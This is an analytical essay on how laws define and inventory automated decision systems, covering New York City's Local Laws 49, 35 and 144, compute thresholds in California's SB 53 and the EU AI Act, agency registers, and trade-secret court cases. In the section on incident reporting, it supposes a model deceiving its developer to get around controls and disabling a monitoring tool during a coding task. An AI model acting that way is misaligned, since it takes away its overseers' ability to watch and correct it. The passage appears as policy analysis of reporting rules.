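City officials said that defining the covered systems was a real obstacle, because nobody could recommend procedures for a class of systems without knowing what was in it. But critics thought the argument over definitions gave the city an excuse to avoid showing anyone its systems.

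The officials had a reasonable case on the recommendations. Local Law 49 called for a procedure that would let people get an explanation of any decision a system assisted. If the term covered spreadsheets, the city would have to explain even decisions based on simple arithmetic. Some members feared that such a wide scope would make the recommendations impossible to carry out and distract the city from the tools the Council had meant to address.

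However, the law had already provided for this. The first of the task force's six subjects was criteria for deciding which systems its procedures should cover. The Council had asked the task force to start with a broad class of systems and narrow it, and the ranking proposal was a late attempt to do so.

A vague definition is a much weaker reason for not examining systems. It creates doubt about borderline cases, but nobody doubted that the fire department's risk score was an automated decision system. The score met the law's definition, the coalition's and the checklist's. The task force could have studied it in the first month and left harder cases, such as spreadsheets, for later.

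The best evidence for the critics comes from two of the members, Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (April 2019), they said that the city had not identified a single system despite numerous requests. They said it had responded by citing privacy and security, which are separate concerns from the definition. On the day before the hearing, the city finally suggested that it might provide two examples at some point.

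The task force had designed forms, called "ADS Cards," that asked the people who built or ran a system for specific details about it. According to Stoyanovich and Barocas, the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons they never learned. Cahn also claimed that the city already held similar cards for dozens of systems, with data on their performance, but did not share them. He gave no source, and his claim deserves less weight than the testimony of two sitting members.

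The definition was a real problem, but it did not justify the delay. Two agencies had presented tools to the task force by 30 May 2019, even though its members still disagreed about the definition. It is harder to say whether officials deliberately used the dispute to stall. Some of them, like Hafetz, seem to have been sincerely troubled by the breadth of the law, and sincere concerns can also delay a committee.

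Rashida Richardson, who edited the critics' shadow report, later argued in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022) for two definitions, depending on a law's aim. A law that sets up a study or an inventory should use a broad definition, because its purpose is to find out what systems exist. A law that bans or restricts systems, or requires audits, needs a definition with clear limits because it imposes real burdens.

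Her broad definition covers any tool that uses computation to automate or aid government decisions, and lists 25 possible functions, including "listing" and "calculating". It would include the bed count. Her narrow definition covers only tools that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety, and lists only five functions, such as predicting and classifying.

Richardson also warns against definitions built from technical terms like "neural networks", because judges and officials may not know what the terms mean and the techniques will change. This advice would have suited New York, where the task force had a broad definition and the job of studying what existed. But a broad inventory still takes time to compile, so it needs some lower limit on what it includes. If 50 agencies each had 1,000 spreadsheets and spent ten minutes describing each one, the work would take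 more than 8,000 hours.

### Local Law 35 and the word "materially"

New York City had a working definition by the time its agencies reported on the tools they used in 2021. It told them to report automated systems that turned data into a result used to make a prediction, determine a course of action or otherwise influence a decision, subject to further conditions.

The New York City Council then defined "algorithmic tool" in Local Law 35 for later inventories. A tool must derive from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or "other similar methods of data analysis". It must also help make decisions and carry out policies that "materially impact" the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. The law excludes calculators, spellcheckers, spreadsheets, electronic communications and tools for internal matters such as ordering supplies.

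Like the checklist, this solves the spreadsheet problem in a few lines, but the wording is ambiguous. The list of exclusions ends with the condition that the tool "does not materially affect" the public. If the condition applies to the whole list, a spreadsheet that ranks people for housing could still count as an algorithmic tool. If it applies only to the last item, internal management tools, the same spreadsheet is exempt however much it affects the public. The grammar allows either reading, and an agency that doesn't want to report a spreadsheet would prefer the second.

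The requirement about technique could also exclude important software. An agency could argue that the school-matching algorithm does not derive from any method of data analysis. But the law expressly includes tools that develop categories to determine what resources particular people get. The better reading is probably that school matching is covered, though in practice this depends on the agency adopting that reading.

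### How an employer can describe its way out of Local Law 144

Local Law 144 applies to private employers, who have more to gain from being outside the definition. It covers computational processes that are derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and that produce a score, classification or recommendation. A process is covered only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion.

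The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tightened the phrase in rules that it adopted in April 2023. Under the rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone, and considers nothing else;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that other factors, including human judgement, had led to.

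In ordinary English, a tool can substantially assist a decision without being the most important factor in it. The rules gave employers a clearer test than the Council's phrase, but they made the law much easier to avoid.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining a résumé-scoring tool with a recruiter's rating and a skills test, each scored out of 100. If the tool is weighted at 40% and the other two at 30% each, the tool counts for more than either of the other factors, and the employer needs a bias audit. If the employer changes the weights to 34% for the recruiter's rating and 33% each for the tool and the test, the tool no longer meets the second condition.

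The tool may still largely decide who gets the job, because recruiters often rate most applicants about the same. If the recruiter's ratings have a 34% weight and all fall between 60 and 70, they can separate two applicants by at most 3.4 points in the final score. If the tool's scores have a 33% weight and run from 0 to 100, they can separate the same two applicants by up to 33 points. The recruiter's ratings can therefore affect the ranking far less than the tool's scores, despite having the largest weight. A regulator could argue that the tool was overruling the recruiter, but the employer would reply that it had only added up three numbers.

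Many employers use no numerical weights, which makes avoidance even easier. A company can write in its hiring policy that recruiters "consider the score alongside the whole application". A careful recruiter with 20 applications may do that, but with 2,000 applications and the same software and policy, the recruiter will probably start at the top of the list and stop once there are enough good candidates.

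The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and it does not have to tell the city if it decides it is exempt. An outsider who finds no published audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that falls outside the definition, or is breaking the law. The department has also said that the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to find and contact people who have not yet applied. The law therefore does not protect someone the software never recommends inviting, although the effect on them is much like a rejection.

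A better rule would require employers to test a tool for bias if recruiters see its score or ranking before deciding, whatever weight the employers claim to give the result. This would cover more employers and cost them more, but an inspector could check whether the rule applied by looking at the software.

### Counting operations

Coverage under frontier AI laws depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model, which avoids arguments about human discretion. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and it does not depend on how customers later use the model. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, so the laws cover roughly the right companies.

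California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced a test based on spending on computation with the same revenue threshold.

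The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in this category, based on factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. The Act's basic duties apply to all general-purpose models, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest counting a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

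A standard approximation gives the number of operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the count includes only those parameters.

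Take a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 4 × 10^13 training tokens (40 trillion):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

A developer might train a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly ten times the EU threshold but 4% below California's. If the developer then uses another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model passes California's threshold too.

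A developer could avoid California's law by cutting the training data from 40 trillion tokens to 37 trillion. The original run would then use about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, and the total after reinforcement learning would be about 9.9 × 10^25. The model would probably be almost as good. Any numerical threshold has this weakness, but it matters less if the largest developers are far above the threshold, since they would have to give up a lot of performance to get below it.

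Starting from someone else's model could have a similar effect. California defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. If one company released the 9.6 × 10^25 model and another added 2 × 10^25 operations of training, the total would exceed 10^26, but neither company appears to meet the definition. The Commission's guidelines deal with this more directly by treating a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The second company would not meet that test either, because a third of the original computation is 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

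### What the thresholds miss

Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over three years later. A fixed threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones lawmakers meant to cover.

This had already partly happened by early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

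Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap because the smaller model benefits from the larger one's training without repeating it. The EU Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation towards the total, but this adds little. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model could write a trillion tokens of training text with about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the computation used to train it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, directly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

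Training totals also leave out the computation that a model uses when it answers a question. A reasoning model often does better when it works through a problem for longer before replying. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning where it used to write 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much computation, but its training total and therefore its legal status stay the same.

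A law that applies only to models placed on the market can miss those a company keeps for its own use, even if they pass the law's compute threshold. The EU Act's main duties depend on market placement, and its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside them if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. California's definition depends on training, so the law covers a model before anyone outside the company can use it, and large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally. California's rule is better here because a model that helps design its successor or has access to the company's computers could do serious harm without being released.

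The revenue test also has a gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it sold anything. In California it would have the lighter duties of a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework. The test reasonably spares small businesses, but it also spares well-funded laboratories that have no product and could easily afford to write a framework.

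### Keeping a definition up to date

| Measure | What it covers | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 49 | Any computerized algorithm that helps an agency make decisions affecting the public | No longer relevant; the task force has dissolved |
| Local Law 35 | Data-analysis tools that materially affect the public, but not spreadsheets | City Council |
| Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools whose output stands alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions | City Council; the enforcing department can change its rules |
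| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | State legislature |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations, and others that the Commission designates | European Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council of the EU |

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature, but it cannot make the changes itself. If it found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become as dangerous as those the law covers, the law still would not apply to them until legislators passed a new bill and the governor signed it. That could take years, given the fight over SB 1047.

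The EU has a faster procedure. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, objects within a few months. It can raise the threshold when 10^25 operations becomes ordinary, or lower it when smaller models become more capable. It can also designate individual models without waiting for an amendment. The factors it considers are much like those the New York task force listed, since both combine technical features with the scale of a system's effects. But the Commission has the legal power to decide which models qualify, while the task force could only recommend that a future office write guidelines.

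Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, developers cannot be sure that those models will stay outside the stricter rules. The Commission also has to know enough about a model to designate it, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to volunteer that information. Combining the two approaches would probably work best. A fixed threshold would cover the largest developers automatically, and a regulator could add a smaller model when tests show that it has dangerous capabilities. New York City could do something similar with its inventory by naming a few types of system that agencies must always report, such as risk scores for families, and letting an office add others, including some spreadsheets.

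## Getting agencies and developers to report their own systems

An overseer cannot apply even a perfect definition to systems it does not know about. New York's task force had this problem from the start, because only the agencies knew what software they ran. In early April 2019, its co-chairs told the City Council that the city did not plan to compile a list of these systems. At the first public forum, on 30 April, members confirmed that they still did not have one, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

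Local Law 49 did not require a list of systems, so the city could argue that it did not have to provide one. But Richardson points out that no city official had claimed that listing systems was outside the task force's job. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give task force members a legal right to demand them. The Council never amended the law, and members eventually saw only the four systems that cleared the city's legal review.

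### Why agencies held back

City officials gave workload as one reason for not compiling a full list of systems. The co-chairs thought it would be too exhaustive, according to a press article that Low (2019) reposted. That was true of a list that included every spreadsheet, but not of one limited to the best-known systems, which AI Now soon charted from public sources.

The other reasons were legal review and security. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force reported that some of its members believed the city first had to check whether privacy law, security rules or vendors' rights allowed it to show them a system. This check is reasonable before the city hands over code or case files, but not before it names a system. Stoyanovich and Barocas added that members could not weigh the risks of disclosure without basic facts about the systems and the specific concerns about each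 one.

Agencies also had little to gain from a complete list, because its benefits go mostly to people outside the agency. An official who reports a tool has to spend time describing it, and may later have to answer questions from a journalist or a council member. Leaving the tool out saves that time and carries no penalty. The list can end up short even when everyone acts in good faith, because a busy official can decide that a borderline tool doesn't count.

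### How a tool gets into the Local Law 35 report

Local Law 35 made the list a legal requirement, but agencies still decide what to put on it. Each year the city's Office of Technology and Innovation sends them guidance, which it publishes in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The guidance splits the law's definition into three tests, covering data analysis, decision-making and effect on the public, and an agency must report only the tools that meet all three.

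The guidance applies the tests to invented examples. An agency must report a risk score that helps decide who gets a service, but not a model that predicts which city vehicles will break down. It also need not report an online form that screens applicants for a benefit if state law sets the eligibility criteria, because applying fixed criteria does not count as data analysis.

The last exclusion is a serious gap. Even if such a form contained the kind of mistakes that programmers made in Colorado's benefits software, a New York agency would not have to list it in the inventory.

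Agencies don't apply the exclusion consistently, either. The school system reports its matching algorithm, which follows fixed rules, and a formula that averages teachers' classroom ratings using weights set in union negotiations. Reporting both is good for the public, but it shows how much an agency's disclosures depend on who fills in the form.

For each tool, the agency then fills in up to 18 fields. These cover the items the law lists, as well as the people the tool affects and whether staff must approve what it does. No field covers how often the tool is wrong or whether anyone has tested it for bias. Agencies also don't have to report contract terms, subcontractors or the price, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024), a summary of a Council hearing.

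The entry for the child-welfare tool is one of the fuller ones. According to the entry, a quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year and picks those the tool scores highest. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The agency trained the current version on about 815,000 observations, up from about 142,000 for the previous version. But the entry describes the inputs only as administrative data, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. It does not mention neighbourhood or family size, which City & State reported among the variables, so a parent could not tell from the entry whether the family's address mattered.

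The police entry for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, omits how often police confirm a shooting after an alert, a figure residents would want to know. It explains that the vendor's acoustic experts check each sound and that the system sends notifications "for confirmed gunfire". In 2024 the city comptroller's auditors found that police had confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of alerts in the months sampled. Some of the other alerts may have been real shots that left no evidence.

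New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) does not require a note when an agency withholds a tool under the law's exemptions, so readers cannot tell whether a tool was withheld or does not exist. The technology office compiles the entries by 31 March. The latest report came out in late March 2026, so a tool that an agency began using in January 2025 could have been in use for more than a year before the public heard of it.

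### From 31 tools to 86

| Year of use | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The number of reported tools rose by 56% in 2025, the largest increase so far. Some of the increase came from new software, such as AI transcription that a contracts office began using in July 2025, and some came from better reporting of old software. For example, the city comptroller's office reported for the first time in 2025 and listed Google Translate, which it had used since January 2014.

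The technology office had also widened its guidance. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), agencies should now treat tools that create or edit information for the public as having a material effect. Translation and captioning software meets that test, so Zoom's automatic captions appear in the same list as police facial recognition. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much consequential software the city uses.

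New participants account for little of the growth in reported tools. Twelve agencies took part for the first time in 2024 and together reported one tool. Two more joined in 2025 and reported two. Most of the 2025 increase came from agencies that had taken part before, such as the youth department, which went from no tools to five. The police department's count fell from four to three.

Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 39 reported no tools. That may be correct for the Landmarks Preservation Commission, but it is harder to judge for a large agency such as the housing authority, because the report doesn't explain why an agency reported none.

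At a Council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office said compliance with the law was 100% for all four years, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). He presumably meant that every agency had responded, because the office has no independent count of tools to compare with the responses. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez noted that earlier reports had listed both how many tools agencies identified and how many they reported. The city stopped giving the first number when it moved from a mayoral order to Local Law 35, so readers lost their only measure of how much the city filtered out.

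### What state auditors found

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had shown how large that gap could be. His auditors examined the city's child welfare, police, education and buildings agencies in detail. Their report, which covered January 2019 to November 2022, found that agencies across the city had submitted 23 tools in 2020 but that the city had published only 16, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The city advised the probation department that it did not need to disclose tools it had submitted. The department reported none for 2024 or 2025.

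The education department had never reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans, and did not include it among the seven tools it listed for 2025. Schools may have stopped using it, but the inventory doesn't show when a tool was dropped or why one was never listed.

The auditors also warned that agencies could avoid disclosing tools in a pilot phase. Local Law 35 should have closed this gap, because it covers any tool that an agency used at least once during the year. The law does much less about contractors. The buildings department told the auditors that it used no AI itself, but it let approved private inspectors use AI when they checked building facades. The department did not think it was responsible for overseeing that use and kept no record of the tools. It still reported zero tools for 2025, and residents have no way to find out whether software helped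 inspect a particular facade.

Only the child-welfare agency kept detailed records of its AI tools, so the other three could have filled in the city's form honestly and still left tools out. Poor records are probably a bigger obstacle to full reporting than deliberate concealment.

DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly carried out three recommendations: to adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in policy and fill them. Smart Cities Dive reported that the technology office still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city did not keep a complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to McDonough, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

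The technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That shows more disclosure, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about completeness, because agencies could be adopting new tools faster than the list grows.

New York State has had similar trouble getting its own agencies to report their AI use. In its first inventory, published in December 2025, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that directly affects the public, and they listed 19 programs. New York Focus' *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026) compared the inventory with contracts and public announcements and found several omissions. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only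 homeland security listed it.

The state may have approved some of these omissions, since agencies can ask to withhold tools for privacy or safety reasons. Dru Rai, the state's technology director, guessed that such requests explained the short list. The state had not independently checked the entries, and it did not tell New York Focus how many agencies had submitted anything.

### Police surveillance and the POST Act

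The police department has a second disclosure duty, under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020. The department had fought the proposal since 2017, arguing that it would help criminals and terrorists. The Act requires the department to publish a policy for each surveillance technology that explains what the technology does, the rules for its use, how long the department keeps the data and who else can see it. The inspector general for the police department, an independent office within the city's Department of Investigation, must audit compliance every year.

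The department published 36 policies in 2021. They cover several technologies missing from its latest Local Law 35 report, which lists three tools. These include licence plate readers and software that maps people's social networks. Some of them may fall outside Local Law 35, but a plate reader uses software to recognize characters in an image, and a match can lead officers to stop a car. The POST Act covers surveillance, and officials find it harder to argue that a system isn't surveillance than that it isn't an "algorithmic tool".

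In November 2022 the inspector general found that the department had largely complied with the letter of the Act, but that its policies had too little detail to be used for the full audit the Act required. The department had grouped different technologies under a single policy, repeated general language from one policy to the next, and described outside recipients of data without naming them.

In a later review, the office criticized the department for adding new devices, such as a security robot, to existing policies instead of writing new ones. The Council amended the Act in 2025 to require the department to write more specific policies and give the inspector general an itemized list of its surveillance technologies.

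The POST Act's advantage over Local Law 35 is that it required the inspector general, who works outside the police department, to read the department's disclosures and report what was wrong with them. The inspector general could not order the department to fix the problems, but the findings gave the Council a specific list of loopholes to close. Nobody has a similar duty under Local Law 35, although the city's new accountability office might take it on.

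### Registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and San Francisco

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of algorithms together in September 2020. Their entries were easier to read than New York's and explained each system's data, human oversight and risks, but each register listed few systems. Amsterdam started with three, which checked parked cars, sorted complaints about public spaces and helped find illegal holiday rentals. Helsinki started with five, mostly chatbots.

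The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers as a model for other governments. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers risked becoming "ethics theater", because a tidy page about a parking system can make government AI look harmless while more dangerous uses get no attention. This was a fair criticism of the first entries, but it is a weaker argument against registers in general, since a city can start with easy cases and add harder ones.

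A 2024 San Francisco law requires the city's chief information officer to publish an inventory of the AI the city uses. It requires more information than New York's law does, including whether anyone has tested a system for accuracy and bias. But city departments supply that information, so the inventory can still omit systems they overlook.

Without an independent count of systems, no one can say what share any of these registers covers, and governments often don't have such a count themselves. Jonk and Iren (2021), in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, interviewed 12 officials at eight Dutch municipal organisations and learned that some departments might be using such systems "under the radar", often with outside companies. They had chosen organisations already interested in data analysis, so others may know even less. They also found that these organisations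 mostly communicated about algorithms in response to bad press, which suggests that a voluntary register will tend to list systems that have already caused a scandal.

There is little evidence that ordinary residents use the registers. New York's technology office held four public sessions about its report at Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each. In response to their comments, the office asked agencies how independently each tool acts and how often they use it. The registers' main readers seem to be journalists, auditors and researchers. The small readership is not a failure, since few people read company accounts either, but a register has to be detailed enough for a specialist to find a problem in it.

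### What frontier developers have to report

Outsiders can notice some omissions by frontier developers much more easily than omissions by city agencies. Millions of people know when a company releases a major model, and they can check whether it has published a safety report. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its usual report on safety tests, and journalists and researchers complained until one appeared about three weeks later. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI used a definition to excuse itself from reporting, much as a city agency might, but outsiders could see that it had.

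SB 53 has since made much of this voluntary reporting mandatory. Large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

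Published commitments let outsiders check a developer's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and its rating of the model. Local Law 35 entries contain no commitments, so outsiders could not use them to make a similar accusation.

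Incidents are much harder for outsiders to see. Frontier developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

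The definition of an incident is surprisingly narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copies the weights and keeps them for later, the theft isn't reportable under this part of the definition, although the state would surely want to know about it.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The word "materially" gives developers much the same discretion as it gives city agencies under Local Law 35. If a model disabled a monitoring tool during an ordinary coding task and an engineer restored it within minutes, one company might report this as a warning of something worse, while another might treat it as a software bug.

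The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about incidents. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights) within five, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

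The code also requires a framework and a report on each model, but these go to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The public therefore gets less to read than in California, but the regulator gets more detail. The European approach is probably better for detecting a weak safety test, if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read the reports closely. California's is better if the regulator is slow or reluctant to act, because outsiders can read what companies publish and point out problems.

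### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, roughly measures how much developers disclose. Companies get one point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as the sources of a model's training data, the computation used and the results of safety tests. The most recent scores in this table are from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

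| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average score rose by 21 points, then fell by 17. The fall is partly because the researchers changed many of the items in 2025 and scored a different group of companies. Still, the scores of all four developers in the table fell, and Meta's almost halved. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so low scores are due more to companies' choices than to any technical barrier to disclosure.

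The 2024 rise came when the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and many revealed things they had not published before. Asking companies directly for answers that would be published worked fairly well, even without a law. But the gains did not last, which supports making the most important disclosures compulsory.

A company can get a high score for an unsafe model because it earns the point for describing its safety tests, whether the tests were good or bad. The researchers usually cannot confirm the description.

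### Checking a developer's word

| What the developer reports | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Read it and compare it with earlier versions |
| A report for each new model | Check that it came out with the model |
| Test results for the released model | Repeat some of the tests on the public version |
| Test results for a version without safeguards | Little, unless the developer gives testers access |
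| Computation used in training | Make a rough estimate |
| Security of the model's weights | Take the developer's word |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Take the developer's word |
| Safety incidents | Take the developer's word, unless the harm is public or an employee speaks up |

The items that outsiders can check mostly concern released models, so they have to trust the developer about what happens inside the company, where some of the most serious problems could begin. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This improves on Local Law 35, which does not require agencies to report on risk. But the developer writes the summaries, and the state has no separate source to compare them with.

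Cities can check more easily by using contract records, which exist whether or not an agency fills in an AI form. New York Focus found Dataminr at the State Police by looking at such records. New York City could match its inventory against its software contracts every year and ask agencies to explain the differences. This would miss free tools and software that staff wrote themselves, but it would catch most purchased systems and take only a few weeks' work.

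When an incident happens inside an AI company, the evidence is in the company's own logs, test results and staff messages rather than in a public record. A regulator needs a right to see these records to check an incident report or find out why there wasn't one.

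## Access to proprietary systems

When a regulator asks for a company's records, the company is likely to say they are trade secrets. Software vendors have given cities the same answer for years, including vendors whose software helps make decisions about city residents.

### How a purchase makes a formula secret

Suppose a benefits agency buys a service that scores claims for fraud risk. The vendor runs the model on its own servers. The agency sends the vendor each claimant's details and gets back a score from 0 to 100, and staff investigate the claims with the highest scores.

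The vendor owns the model and only licenses its use, so the agency has no right to publish it. The contract usually also requires the agency to keep the vendor's technical documents confidential. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) describes government contracts with "sweeping protections for trade secrets and intellectual property rights". State records laws also let an agency withhold trade secrets, which are, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. The confidentiality clause helps the vendor show that its documents qualify, because it is evidence of reasonable care.

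Often the agency has no records to withhold. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that records laws apply to documents the government holds and "do not directly reach" the private companies that supply its AI. The benefits agency has received only scores, so it can truthfully tell a claimant that it has no record of how the model works. This is worse for the claimant than a refusal, because a judge can overrule an agency that withholds a document but can rarely make it produce one it never had.

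Suing an agency for records it holds can be slow and may reveal little. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, sued the New York Police Department and forced it to release some of its correspondence with three predictive-policing companies. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard project on city government, the public still knew little about how the department's system worked or whether it reduced crime.

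### Forty-two requests in 23 states

The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested the records laws more widely in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They sent 42 requests about six predictive programs to state and local agencies in 23 states. The programs included a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, two predictive-policing products and tools for screening reports of child abuse.

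Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the formula, with its factors and weights, and a substantial account of how its developers built it. The county had commissioned its own child-welfare tool, so it had the documents and the right to share them. Other agencies sent fragments, said they had no relevant records, or did not reply. Some courts said that records laws did not apply to them, or that their agreement with the foundation behind the pretrial score barred disclosure.

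Brauneis and Goodman blamed the poor results on three things: agencies and vendors had not recorded important decisions about the models, governments had not insisted on disclosure when buying the models, and contractors claimed trade secrecy. Abolishing the trade-secret exemption would therefore have solved only part of the problem. A records law can't reveal why a child-welfare tool flags the top 5% of families instead of the top 10% if nobody recorded the reason.

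They also concluded that the public could learn a great deal without source code. Agencies, they wrote, should be able to disclose, among other things, what a model predicts, the data its developers used or chose to leave out, how the developers weighed false alarms against missed cases, and the results of any validation study. An agency could obtain most of this from a vendor as a condition of sale.

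### Three court cases

A person harmed by a score can ask a court for more than a records office will give. Judges responded differently to such requests in three American cases decided within about 16 months of each other.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had considered his high-risk score from COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica analysed in Florida. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the vendor, Northpointe, kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It told courts not to let the score determine a sentence, and required future reports to judges to include a written warning about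 its limits.

Someone who can check the inputs to a formula but not how it weighs them cannot tell whether the resulting score is right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the court asked how it worked.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district rated them by their estimated effect on pupils' test scores and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and refused to show its method to the teachers or the district. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to guard against being dismissed by mistake. He did not order SAS to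 publish anything. If a secret formula is incompatible with fair procedure, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district later settled.

This seems the better principle, because it puts the burden on the government that chose the tool. SAS could keep its algorithm secret, but the district could not then use it to dismiss people. Loomis had a weaker case partly because the judge had treated his score as one factor among several, which is how nearly every agency describes its software's output.

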